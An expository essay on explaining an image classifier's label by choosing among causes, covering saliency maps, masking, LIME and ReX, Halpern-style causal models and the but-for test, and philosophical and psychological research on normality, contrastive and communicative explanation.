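# Choosing the most important causes when explaining an image classifier's output

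## What explaining one output of an image classifier involves

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "bus", to a picture. Explaining one of its outputs means identifying the parts or properties of the picture that led to the label. Every picture has many parts and properties, so whoever explains the output has to choose among them. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that a good explanation can raise a user's confidence in the result, while one that makes no sense may indicate a problem with the system. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reviewed the main explanation tools and found that they share no definition of an explanation.

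An image classifier is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose coefficients are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has typical inputs and outputs. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the label. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores, one for each class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) notes that lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise a class's probability, so a class's raw score and its probability can change separately. The label changes only when a different class becomes the most probable.

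It is hard to work out the reason for a label from a network's coefficients, because it is hard to retrace how the layers process the pixels. In fields such as healthcare, the network is also often proprietary, so outsiders cannot see the coefficients at all. Many researchers therefore treat the classifier as a black box. They change the image, run the classifier again and record the output.

An explanation can concern one picture or a whole class. Chockler and colleagues call the first kind local and the second global, and Simonyan and colleagues produced one of each from the same network. For the global one they picked a class $c$ and searched for the image $I$ that maximises

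$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2,$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the raw score of the class and the second term is a penalty on extreme pixel values. They left the network alone and adjusted the pixels step by step. The result is an artificial picture in which several aspects of the class's appearance are jumbled together. For the local explanation they took an actual photograph and ranked its pixels by their influence on the score. The global picture is no substitute for the ranking. If a photograph shows a cat half hidden behind a sofa, much of what the global picture of "cat" contains will be missing from it, and the classifier must have got to "cat" from what was left.

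### Saliency maps, masking and superpixels

Researchers usually display a ranking of pixels as a saliency map, or heat map, which colours each pixel by its importance. To compute importance, Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score near the given photograph by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ contains a weight for each pixel value. Each weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to that value, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight changes the score a lot. A single backward pass through the network computes all the weights, which makes the method very fast. But the approximation holds only for pictures close to the original, so it may fail for a larger change, such as removing a cat's ear.

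Masking tests the larger change directly. It means replacing a feature of the picture with other content to see what the classifier does without it, where a feature is any part or property that one treats as a single candidate cause. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probabilities at each position. One photograph showed a dog with a ball, and for most positions of the square the label was "pomeranian". With the square over the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the label became "tennis ball". A photograph of a car gave a less expected result. The strongest response in the network's upper layers was to some text on the car, yet the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. So a strong response inside the network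 is not a safe guide to what the label depends on, and that is a good reason to test by masking. (Grey is only one possible replacement value. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gap with content from a generative model, because greyed-out pictures look like nothing in the real world.)

A sliding square covers one region at a time, but the label may depend on several regions together. Checking for this requires masking combinations of regions, and there are far too many to test them all. Each feature is either visible or masked, so a picture with $n$ features can be masked in $2^n$ ways. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

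The usual remedy is to handle pixels in groups called superpixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes these as groups of pixels that belong together by local similarity, though some tools cut the picture into rectangles instead. LIME is a widely used explanation tool that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that LIME divides the picture into superpixels, runs the classifier on many copies with some of the superpixels masked, and then fits a simple weighted regression that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible. The regression coefficients serve as importance scores. By default, LIME uses 50 superpixels and tries only 1,000 of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible maskings.

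The result also depends on how the image is divided. Chockler and colleagues point out that LIME never refines its first division, so superpixels that are too large or too crude bring irrelevant pixels into the explanation. Their tool, ReX, divides the image into just four rectangles, tests combinations of them, and then divides the promising pieces again in the same way. They insist on testing combinations because a single piece need not be the cause by itself.

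### Causal models and the but-for test

Masking a feature is a small experiment, and the theory of causal models describes what such an experiment can establish. A causal model consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), $S$ is 1 if Suzy throws a rock and 0 if not, and $W$ is 1 if a window breaks and 0 if not. If nothing else could break the window, the model needs only one equation, $W = S$.

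Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving all the other equations unchanged. When Suzy throws and the window breaks, both variables are 1. If we set $S$ to 0, as if someone had taken the rock out of her hand, the equation gives $W = 0$ and the window stays whole. If we instead set $W$ to 0, as if someone had put up a steel shutter, the equation for $W$ no longer applies, but $S$ is still 1 because Suzy has still thrown her rock. The two interventions show that the throw affects the window and not the reverse, which we couldn't learn from a correlation between throws and broken windows alone.

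The but-for test is the simplest way to get from a causal model to a verdict about causes. It comes from the law, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of whether an act caused a harm: but for the defendant's action, would the harm have happened? Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the exact version. The fact that a variable $X$ has the value $x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome if

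- $X = x$ and the outcome both actually hold, and
- there is some other value $x'$ such that setting $X$ to $x'$ makes the outcome fail.

Suzy's throw passes, since setting $S$ to 0 saves the window.

Lawyers also call the but-for test the necessary-condition test. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if the outcome would have happened even without the other candidates. A cause can have either property without the other. In a stock example, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) has a version in which the fire needs both, so the lightning and the match are each necessary but not sufficient, and each passes the but-for test. In the version in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), either one is enough to start the fire, so neither is necessary and neither passes, although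 the fire clearly had a cause. In the Anglo-American tradition, when two culpable people each do enough to bring about the harm alone, the law holds both liable, even though neither passes the but-for test.

Chockler and Halpern treat an image classifier as a causal model with one variable for each pixel and one for the output, where the network itself is the equation for the output. In the simpler version that Chockler and colleagues use, a pixel's variable is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if it is masked. The output variable is 1 if the label is the same as for the original image and 0 otherwise. Masking a pixel is an intervention, and running the classifier on the masked image gives the value of the output. The model assumes that no pixel causally affects another, which makes images an unusually easy case.

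### A picture in four patches

A made-up example is small enough to work through in full. Take a photograph of a cat on a lawn and divide it into four patches: A contains the ears, B the eyes, C the tail and D only grass. The toy classifier returns "cat" when A and B are both visible, or when C is visible, and "not cat" otherwise. If each letter stands for a variable that is 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when it is masked, the equation for the output is

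$$\text{cat} = \max(A \times B,\; C),$$

which has the same form as the equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for a window at which two people throw rocks, either of which would break it. Four patches allow $2^4 = 16$ maskings.

| Row | Masked | Visible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B, C, D | cat |
| 2 | A | B, C, D | cat |
| 3 | B | A, C, D | cat |
| 4 | C | A, B, D | cat |
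| 5 | D | A, B, C | cat |
| 6 | A, B | C, D | cat |
| 7 | A, C | B, D | not cat |
| 8 | A, D | B, C | cat |
| 9 | B, C | A, D | not cat |
| 10 | B, D | A, C | cat |
| 11 | C, D | A, B | cat |
| 12 | B, C, D | A | not cat |
| 13 | A, C, D | B | not cat |
| 14 | A, B, D | C | cat |
| 15 | A, B, C | D | not cat |
| 16 | A, B, C, D | none | not cat |

The but-for test uses rows 2 to 5, each of which has one patch masked. With only the ears or only the eyes masked, the tail is still visible and the label is still "cat". With the tail masked, the ears and eyes together still produce the label. Masking the grass doesn't change the label either, so no patch passes the test.

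Yet the picture must contain causes of the label, because rows 1 and 16 differ only in whether the patches are visible, and their labels differ. The grass (D) is not one of them, since any two rows that differ only in D have the same label. Each of the other three patches does make a difference in some row, as the tail does between rows 6 and 15. So the but-for test not only fails to find a cause but also fails to distinguish the ears, eyes and tail from the grass.

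The example is contrived, since real classifiers do not follow a rule this tidy, but the difficulty it shows is common. Chockler and Halpern observe that images usually have more than one explanation. In their example, a tool might explain why a picture is labeled a cat by finding the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. They consider each of these a perfectly acceptable explanation, but most existing tools would output just one.

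To explain why the classifier returned "cat" for the picture of the cat on the lawn, we have to choose which patches to name. Naming all of them would include the grass. The classifier still returns "cat" when everything but the tail is masked (row 14), and also when everything but the ears and eyes is masked (row 11). An explanation that names only the tail, or only the ears and eyes, therefore leaves out patches that would have been enough on their own. Giving each patch a score would postpone the choice, and we would still have to decide how to divide the credit.

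## Why events have countless causes and how people choose among them

Anyone who explains an event has to choose which of its causes to name. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this choice since at least the nineteenth century, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1980s. Much of the argument is about the difference between "a cause" and "the cause". An event can have many causes, but calling one of them "the cause" singles it out. The but-for test can at most establish that something is a cause.

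### How the list of causes grows

Suppose that someone lights a match and a fire starts. The fire also needed oxygen, so the oxygen passes the but-for test just as the match does. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write the case as

$$F = \min(M, O),$$

where $F$, $M$ and $O$ are 1 if there is a fire, a lit match and oxygen, and 0 if not. The match and the oxygen have the same place in the equation, and a fuller model would add dry wood and much else. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produce it. In a passage that Halpern and Hitchcock quote, he concluded that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and withhold it from the others.

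The philosopher David Lewis, in the essay *Causal Explanation* (1986), describes a car crash whose joint causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes. Cold weather made the road icy and the driver put off buying a new tyre, and we could trace the causes of both back indefinitely. Lewis thinks causal histories in our world are "infinite or merely enormous". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2018) notes that the causes of a physical event can go back to the Big Bang. Even so, most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops.

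The list of causes grows even longer when it includes things that did not happen. For example, a homeowner is on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if that neighbour had watered them, but also if the neighbour on the other side, or anyone else who was able to, had done so. It seems odd to say that all of these people killed the flowers.

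Even a single cause can count as several, because it can be described in more or less detail. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss a pigeon that has learned to peck at a target if it is any shade of red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, it is true both that it pecked because the target was scarlet and that it pecked because the target was red, although the second explanation seems better. Anyone building a causal model faces the same choice when picking the variables. A model of a forest fire that has no variable for unattended campfires cannot include a campfire among the causes.

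Mill also pointed out in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the same kind of effect can often come about in several independent ways. Someone who knows only that a forest burned therefore cannot tell whether a match was involved. Two or more of these ways can occur at once, as when several members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car on his way home from work. He has just driven through a yellow light, and the truck's teenage driver is on drugs. People mention only a few causes when they explain the accident, but Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton traced the story's causal chain and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant.

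### Asking why this happened rather than that

A more exact question can shorten the list of causes. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this example to show that a why-question comes with a set of alternatives, which the context usually supplies. In a question of the form "why this rather than that?", the alternative outcome is called the foil. A main finding of Miller's survey is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other.

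Miller credits Germund Hesslow with the first crisp definition of a contrastive explanation. Such an explanation cites a property that an object has and a set of comparison objects lack. A fly and a beetle both have six legs, so the number of legs cannot explain why an insect is a fly rather than a beetle. In Miller's simplified table, a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two, so the number of eyes can explain it. If the comparison were with a spider, which has eight legs, the number of legs could explain it too.

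The philosopher Peter Lipton stated a similar idea for events. He held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no corresponding event in the history of the second. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought and the tiled house next door does not. Both houses were exposed to the same drought and oxygen, so the thatch explains the difference. If we ask instead why the thatched house burned this summer and not last summer, the drought explains the difference, because the roof was thatched in both summers.

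This shortens the list, but only by removing the causes that the two cases share. If we ask why the house burned rather than not burning, the thatch, the drought, the oxygen and whatever lit the fire are all still candidates, because the fire needed every one of them. Two real houses will also differ in many ways, and any causal difference satisfies Lipton's condition. Hesslow thought that the best explanation brings out the most differences, but it is unclear how to count them.

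Van Fraassen tried to rank the candidates that a foil leaves over. As Harding and colleagues reconstruct his criteria, one explanation is better than another

- if it is more probable, given what we already know,
- if it does more to make the fact probable relative to its alternatives, or
- if it makes the other one redundant, in the sense that once we know the first, learning the second does not change the probability of the fact.

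Harding and colleagues object that the first criterion favours likely causes, while in experiments with jointly necessary causes, people preferred unlikely ones. The last criterion would always favour the latest cause in a chain, but some experiments have found the opposite. Kitcher and Salmon objected earlier that van Fraassen never said what makes a cause relevant to a question, so a sufficiently contrived notion of relevance could let anything explain anything.

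### Picking the abnormal cause

People who ask why something happened often have no foil in mind except the normal course of events. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré distinguished causes from background conditions partly on this basis, and the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski built a model of explanation on Hart and Honoré's observations. Hilton and Slugoski used the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Oxygen in the atmosphere and faulty seals were both necessary for the explosion. The faulty seals are the better explanation because they were abnormal, while oxygen is present at every shuttle launch.

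The same condition can be background in one place and a cause in another. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. Oxygen is unusual there, so most of us would be willing to call it a cause of the fire.

Kahneman and Tversky tested the idea with two versions of the story about Mr Jones. In one he took an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other he took his normal route but left a bit early. Participants imagined they were in his family and completed a sentence that began "if only". Those who read about the unusual route changed the route more often than the other group did, and those who read about the early departure changed the time more often. Participants did not simply change the least probable event in the story. In a second study, participants sympathised with the teenager's family instead, and they more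 often changed something the teenager did. The events were as normal or abnormal as before, so abnormality cannot be the only influence on the choice.

Knobe and Fraser (2008) asked people how much they agreed that a particular person had caused a problem. In their story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, and the receptionist has repeatedly e-mailed reminders of this. Both groups take pens anyway. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later that day, the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Each participant rated only one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree).

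Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2010) repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7. They also ran a version in which the professor was allowed to take pens. These are the average ratings, as Halpern and Hitchcock report them:

| Experiment | Scale | Professor Smith | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | −3 to 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 2.51 |
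| Sytsma and colleagues, professor may take pens | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The but-for test treats the two people alike, because the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pen on the desk. Participants instead rated Smith as more of a cause, but the difference was much smaller in the replication. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, Knobe and Fraser's ratings are 6.2 and 2.8, a gap of 3.4 points, compared with about 1.5 points in the replication. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but Smith's rating of 4.05 is almost exactly the middle of the scale and hardly amounts to agreement that Smith caused the problem.

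The last row of the table shows that the assistant's rating rose by about a point when the professor had permission, even though the assistant did the same thing under the same rule. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as evidence that people judge causes partly by comparing them with each other.

In the story, professors often take pens, so Smith's act was common and was abnormal only in the sense that it broke a rule. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people easily switch between these two senses of "normal". Working out how often people do something is hard, and asking how they are supposed to behave is a convenient substitute.

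The participants may have understood "caused the problem" as "is to blame for the problem". Alicke's experiments lend this some support, since they show that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. The best reply is that Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) found the same effect with norms of proper functioning, such as how an engine is supposed to work, where the faulty part isn't morally to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe also suggest that abnormality matters because people look for causes largely to find something to correct, which is usually whatever departed from the norm.

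But other considerations can outweigh abnormality. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious, and she later died. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three things outside his control, such as unusual traffic. Asked to undo one event, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was abnormal. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road. Each participant read one of three causes for the ice: someone had sprayed the road on purpose, someone had put water on it by accident, or the water came from a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

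### Ranking causes by their most normal witness

Halpern and Hitchcock turned the idea of abnormality into an exact rule for ranking causes, and the wilted flowers show how it works. Let $H$ be 1 if the weather is hot, $W$ be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and $D$ be 1 if the flowers die. The equation is

$$D = H \times (1 - W).$$

In the actual situation, $H = 1$, $W = 0$ and $D = 1$. To show that something was a cause, we have to find a possible situation in which it is different and the flowers live, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a witness. The witness for the heat is the situation in which the weather is cool and nobody waters the flowers. The witness for the neighbour's neglect is the situation in which the weather is hot and the neighbour waters them.

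Halpern and Hitchcock then order the situations from more to less normal and apply two rules. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. And the more normal the best witness for a cause is, the more inclined people should be to name that cause. (They allow for situations that cannot be compared, for example because one is less normal in one respect and the other in another.)

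Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's neglect caused the flowers to die, although none of them disputes the equation. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce each of the main positions by changing only the order:

| Position | Order, from most to least normal | Is the neglect a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | cool weather, what happened, watering | No |
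| Omissions are causes of a secondary kind (Dowe, Hall) | cool weather, watering, what happened | Yes, but a worse one than the heat |
| Omissions are genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | cool weather and watering about equal, then what happened | Yes, about as good as the heat |
| It depends on what the neighbour should have done (McGrath) | watering is at least as normal as what happened only if the neighbour had some duty to water | Only if there was a duty |

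The same rules fit the story about the pens. The witness for Professor Smith is a situation in which Smith follows the rule and the assistant takes a pen, as assistants may. The witness for the assistant is one in which the assistant doesn't take a pen and Smith breaks the rule. Smith is the better cause because the first situation is more normal.

The ranking can also explain why causes seem weaker the further back they lie. In a story that Halpern and Hitchcock base on an 1877 Irish court case, a match sets fire to a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's loses a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match made a difference to his death only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy with Lloyd's, and a mentally unstable executive. These conditions are all atypical, and every witness for the match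 has to include all of them, while a witness for the insurer's loss has to include only the unstable executive. The witness for the loss can therefore be a much more normal situation, which makes the loss a better cause of the death than the match.

One could object that the theory fits every position about the flowers and so does not tell us which is right. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this, because they meant to provide a framework and leave the choice of order to others. They add that the choice is not arbitrary. A lawyer arguing over whether a defendant caused some harm must give reasons for treating one course of events as more normal than another, and the other side could criticise those reasons. Still, we can use the theory to predict what people will say only if we settle the order before we ask them.

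Another difficulty is that some causes tie whatever order is chosen. Take the forest fire for which either the lightning or the arsonist's match was enough. The match makes a difference only if there is no lightning, so its witness is the situation with neither. Since that is also the only witness for the lightning, the two causes must tie, however normal or abnormal each is.

### Imagining how else things could have gone

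People favor some of these causes over others. Harding and colleagues cite a series of studies, published between 2015 and 2023, which consistently found that people prefer to name the abnormal cause when an outcome needs two causes together, but the normal one when either would have been enough. The first preference fits the examples of the oxygen and the pens, but the second shows that people do not always choose the unusual cause.

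Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) and Quillien and Lucas (2023) explain the pattern by supposing that people imagine different ways things could have gone, and judge a cause to be strong if it makes a difference in many of them. Independent evidence supports the idea that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two balls colliding near a gate and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes followed the path the ball would have taken.

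To put numbers on the thatched house example, suppose that 20% of the houses in a region have thatched roofs, that there is a drought 80% of the time, and that the two are independent. Across many combinations of roof and weather at these rates, we can count how often changing one of them would change whether the house burns. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof matters only when there is a drought, which is 80% of the time, and changing the weather matters only when the roof is thatched, which is 20% of the time. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought, which is 20% of the time, and changing the weather matters only when the roof is not thatched, which is 80% of the time.

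| Factor | Changes the outcome if the fire needs both | Changes the outcome if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof (rare) | 80% | 20% |
| Drought (common) | 20% | 80% |

So the rare factor is stronger in the first case and the common factor in the second, as in the experiments. This happens because a factor's strength depends on how often the *other* factor is in the right state. For yes-or-no variables, this count agrees with a causal version of ΔP, an old measure in psychology. ΔP is the difference between the probability of the outcome with the factor and its probability without it.

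A count like this describes thatch and drought in general. It gives the same result for a house that burned in a drought and one that burned in a wet summer, so it cannot fully account for the causes of one particular fire. Quillien and Lucas address this by imagining alternatives in a way that depends on what actually happened. Suppose that each imagined version of the fire keeps the actual state of a factor half of the time and otherwise draws it afresh at the usual rate. If the house was thatched and there was a drought, then 90% of the imagined versions have a drought and 60% have a thatched roof. Changing the roof now matters in 90% of them if the fire needs both factors and in 10% if either is enough. For the drought, the figures are 60% and 40%. As in the earlier count, the roof matters more often than the drought if the fire needs both, and less often if either is enough.

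The case of the professor with the pen is a problem for this theory. Professors in that department routinely take pens, so someone who imagined alternatives as often as they really occur would have no reason to treat Smith differently from the assistant. The theory has to assume that people also imagine more often what *ought* to happen. That may well be true, but then we need to know how people weigh rules against frequencies, which reopens the question of what "normal" means.

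The theory also conflicts with some philosophers' claims about selection, such as Lipton's claim that people prefer necessary causes. In Miller's example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The temperature is necessary and neither mutation is, so Lipton would name the temperature, even if we knew which mutation the beetle had. But suppose that the mutations occur independently, each in 10% of beetles, and that 90% of beetles live at the right temperature. Changing the temperature then makes a difference only in the 19% of cases with at least one mutation, while changing the first mutation makes a difference in the 81% of cases where the temperature is right and the second mutation is absent. The mutation is therefore by far the stronger cause, and naming it also seems more natural when explaining an unusual beetle.

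### Naming the cause that helps the listener

The theories so far describe which causes people select but give little reason for the choice. Harding and colleagues propose a reason. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation and suppose that the speaker picks the cause that will help the listener most.

In their example, a thatched house has burned in a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, asks Alice why it caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He thinks it equally likely that fires depend on thatch alone, on drought alone, on both together, or on either. He is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. Replacing it has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if thatch has nothing to do with fires and −1 if it does.

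Alice knows that a fire needs both thatch and drought. If she tells Bob that the house burned because its roof was thatched, he can rule out that fires depend on drought alone. If she says that it burned because of the drought, he can rule out that they depend on thatch alone. Both answers are true, and they are equally informative because each removes one of his four possibilities, but they are not equally useful. After the first answer, thatch is dangerous in all three remaining possibilities, and the expected payoff of keeping the roof is −1. After the second, thatch is dangerous in two of the three, and the expected payoff is −1/3.

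Harding and colleagues assume that listeners tend to choose the better option but sometimes fail to. If we set the parameter for Bob's rationality in their formula to 1, he replaces the roof with a probability of about 73% after the first answer and 58% after the second. So Alice should mention the thatch. (With these particular payoffs, the advantage depends on Bob being fallible. A perfectly rational Bob would replace his roof after either answer, because both expected payoffs are below 0.)

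The speaker usually does not know what the listener will do with the answer. Harding and colleagues invent a game for this situation. The listener will face similar situations in which the roof and the weather vary at their usual rates. He has to pick one factor to change, and he scores a point whenever changing it changes the outcome. The expected scores are the percentages in the table for the thatched house, so a helpful speaker will name the rare thatch if the fire needed both factors and the common drought if either was enough. The experimental pattern follows from the rates, the causal structure and the assumption that people want to be helpful.

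The account also covers what a listener can infer from what the speaker leaves out. Bob arrives late to meet his friends and finds Charlie cross with him. He knows that his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether to apologise for that too. If Alice has time to give only one reason and says "because you were late", she names the cause Bob already knew, but he can still infer that the birthday played no part, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. Kirfel and colleagues (2022) found that people make such inferences. If they know which of two causes is normal, they can tell from the speaker's choice whether the outcome needed both or just one.

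The account takes its definition of "a cause" from other theories, so it can be used to rank causes but not to determine what counts as one. It also assumes, at least in its worked examples, that the speaker knows all the facts and wants only to help, neither of which is true of a defendant explaining an accident to a judge. It is also unclear why the account should apply to people who rate a statement on a questionnaire, since they are not talking to anyone. Harding and colleagues suggest that these people imagine a listener, but the experiments they cite would give the same results if people judged how strong a cause is for its own sake and speakers then used those judgements.

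### Is the choice in the world or in the speaker?

Many philosophers think that the choice of "the" cause has no place in a theory of causation. In a 1973 paper, Lewis declined to discuss such "invidious discrimination". Ned Hall held that a complete inventory of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and dry wood, even if we normally mention only the lightning. Michael Strevens compared the conventions of communication to the atmosphere above a telescope. An astronomer may need to study how it distorts the light, but only to see the stars more clearly.

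The best evidence for this view is that people can select different causes for the same event. In an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, a physician would attribute a death in a road accident to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, and nothing about the accident makes one explanation more correct than the others.

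Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the equations of a causal model are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. But they think it is a mistake to expect the same objectivity from judgements that one event caused another. These judgements are mainly used to assign responsibility after the fact, and Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms would make them subjective, value-laden and vague, as critics worry.

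Halpern and Hitchcock mainly argue that the equations alone cannot explain people's causal judgments, even about whether something is a cause at all. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which has the same form as the forest burning if there is lightning or a match. Yet people readily call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, while most would deny that the antidote caused the man to survive. Something other than the form of the equations must explain this difference, and Halpern and Hitchcock propose normality.

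Halpern and Hitchcock themselves mention a good reply to this, which is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. There was no poison to neutralise, so in the larger model the antidote no longer counts as a cause, without any appeal to norms. They call this solution arguably preferable. The example therefore shows at most that a model with too few variables gives the wrong result. It better supports the view that choosing the variables is part of the problem.

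The claim that selection has a real basis is easier to defend in a weaker form. Harding and colleagues point out that Hanson's four experts all describe parts of one causal network, and differ because they are talking to different people. The physician may be writing for the police and the carriage-builder for engineers designing the next carriage. Each of them could also be wrong, for instance if the brakes were in order. The burned house is a similar case. If fires need both thatch and drought, and thatch is rarer than drought, then changing the roof would more often change whether a house burns than changing the weather would, whatever anyone's interests are. But Bob cannot change the weather. He can replace his roof or move to an area without droughts, and which cause he most needs to hear about depends on which option he is considering.

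## Treating the features of the image as the full list of causes

Choosing among the causes of a label is much easier if only the features of the image count as candidates, as they generally do in black-box explanation tools. For the cat on the lawn, the complete list is then the four patches. It leaves out the camera, the weather that brought the cat outside and the people who trained the network, though these also contributed to the label.

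In Chockler and Halpern's causal model of a classifier, the features of the image are the full list of causes. The model has a depth of two, because the features form one layer and the output variable depends directly on all of them. Whatever determined the features' values lies outside the model.

Treating the features of the image as the full list of causes removes some of the difficulties of explaining a car crash or a fire. The icy road had causes of its own, which also had causes, but in a causal model of depth two the features cause the output and nothing in the model causes the features, so the chain ends after one step. Anyone with access to the classifier can also test what it would have output without the tail by removing the tail from the picture and running the classifier again, whereas nobody can rerun Mr Jones's drive home without the yellow light.

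The causal model leaves out whatever made the picture and the classifier the way they are. The scene and the camera matter only through the pixels they produced, and the training data and the network's coefficients matter only through the labels the network returns. Some questions therefore cannot be answered from the list of features. For example, if two networks receive the same photograph and one returns "cat" and the other "dog", the pixels cannot explain the difference. The explanation for why only the first network got it right has to come from the networks' coefficients or training data.

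### What causal independence makes easier

Features are causally independent if changing some of them doesn't change the others. When features are independent, we can drop a complication from Halpern's general definition of a cause, which is that we may hold some other facts fixed when applying the but-for test. An example from Ned Hall shows why the general definition includes it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since the bottle would have shattered without it. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

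Holding this fact fixed makes a difference because whether Billy's rock hits the bottle depends on whether Suzy's does. When we mask one patch of a picture, the other patches keep their values anyway. A cause of the label is therefore a label-changing set, meaning a set of features whose masking changes the label and which contains no smaller set that does the same. The picture of the cat has two such sets, the ears with the tail (A and C) and the eyes with the tail (B and C). The ears, eyes and tail are each part of a cause, and the grass is part of none. When we masked one patch at a time, the but-for test could not tell the grass from the other three.

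An explanation should also name features that are enough for the label. Chockler and Halpern say that a set of features is a sufficient cause if

- the features actually have the values in question and the classifier actually returns the label,
- giving the features these values produces the label whatever the rest of the picture contains,
- no smaller set would do, and
- at least one of the features is part of a cause of the label.

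The last of these, the necessity condition, is awkward to check because it requires searching through other sets of features. But Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 shows that causally independent features satisfy it automatically if they satisfy the other conditions. The theorem also assumes that any combination of feature values can occur, that the output depends directly only on the features, and that at least one combination gets a different label.

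The proof is short. Take a sufficient set, such as the tail. Some change to the picture makes the label disappear, so we can pick such a change that is as small as possible, in the sense that no part of it would be enough. The features it alters are a cause of the label. They must include at least one member of the sufficient set, because otherwise the whole sufficient set would still have its original values and the label would have stayed. In the cat picture, both label-changing sets contain the tail. The other sufficient set consists of the ears and eyes, and each label-changing set contains one of them. (The argument doesn't use the condition that no smaller set would do. That condition is there to keep superfluous features such as the grass out of the explanation.)

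The theorem fails without causal independence. Chockler and Halpern give an abstract example that we can picture as a lamp wired to a switch, with an alarm that sounds if either is on. Suppose both are on. The lamp being on is sufficient for the alarm, but if we unscrew the bulb, the alarm still sounds because the switch is on. Turning off the switch also turns off the lamp, which silences the alarm. The switch is therefore a cause by itself, and the lamp is not part of any cause.

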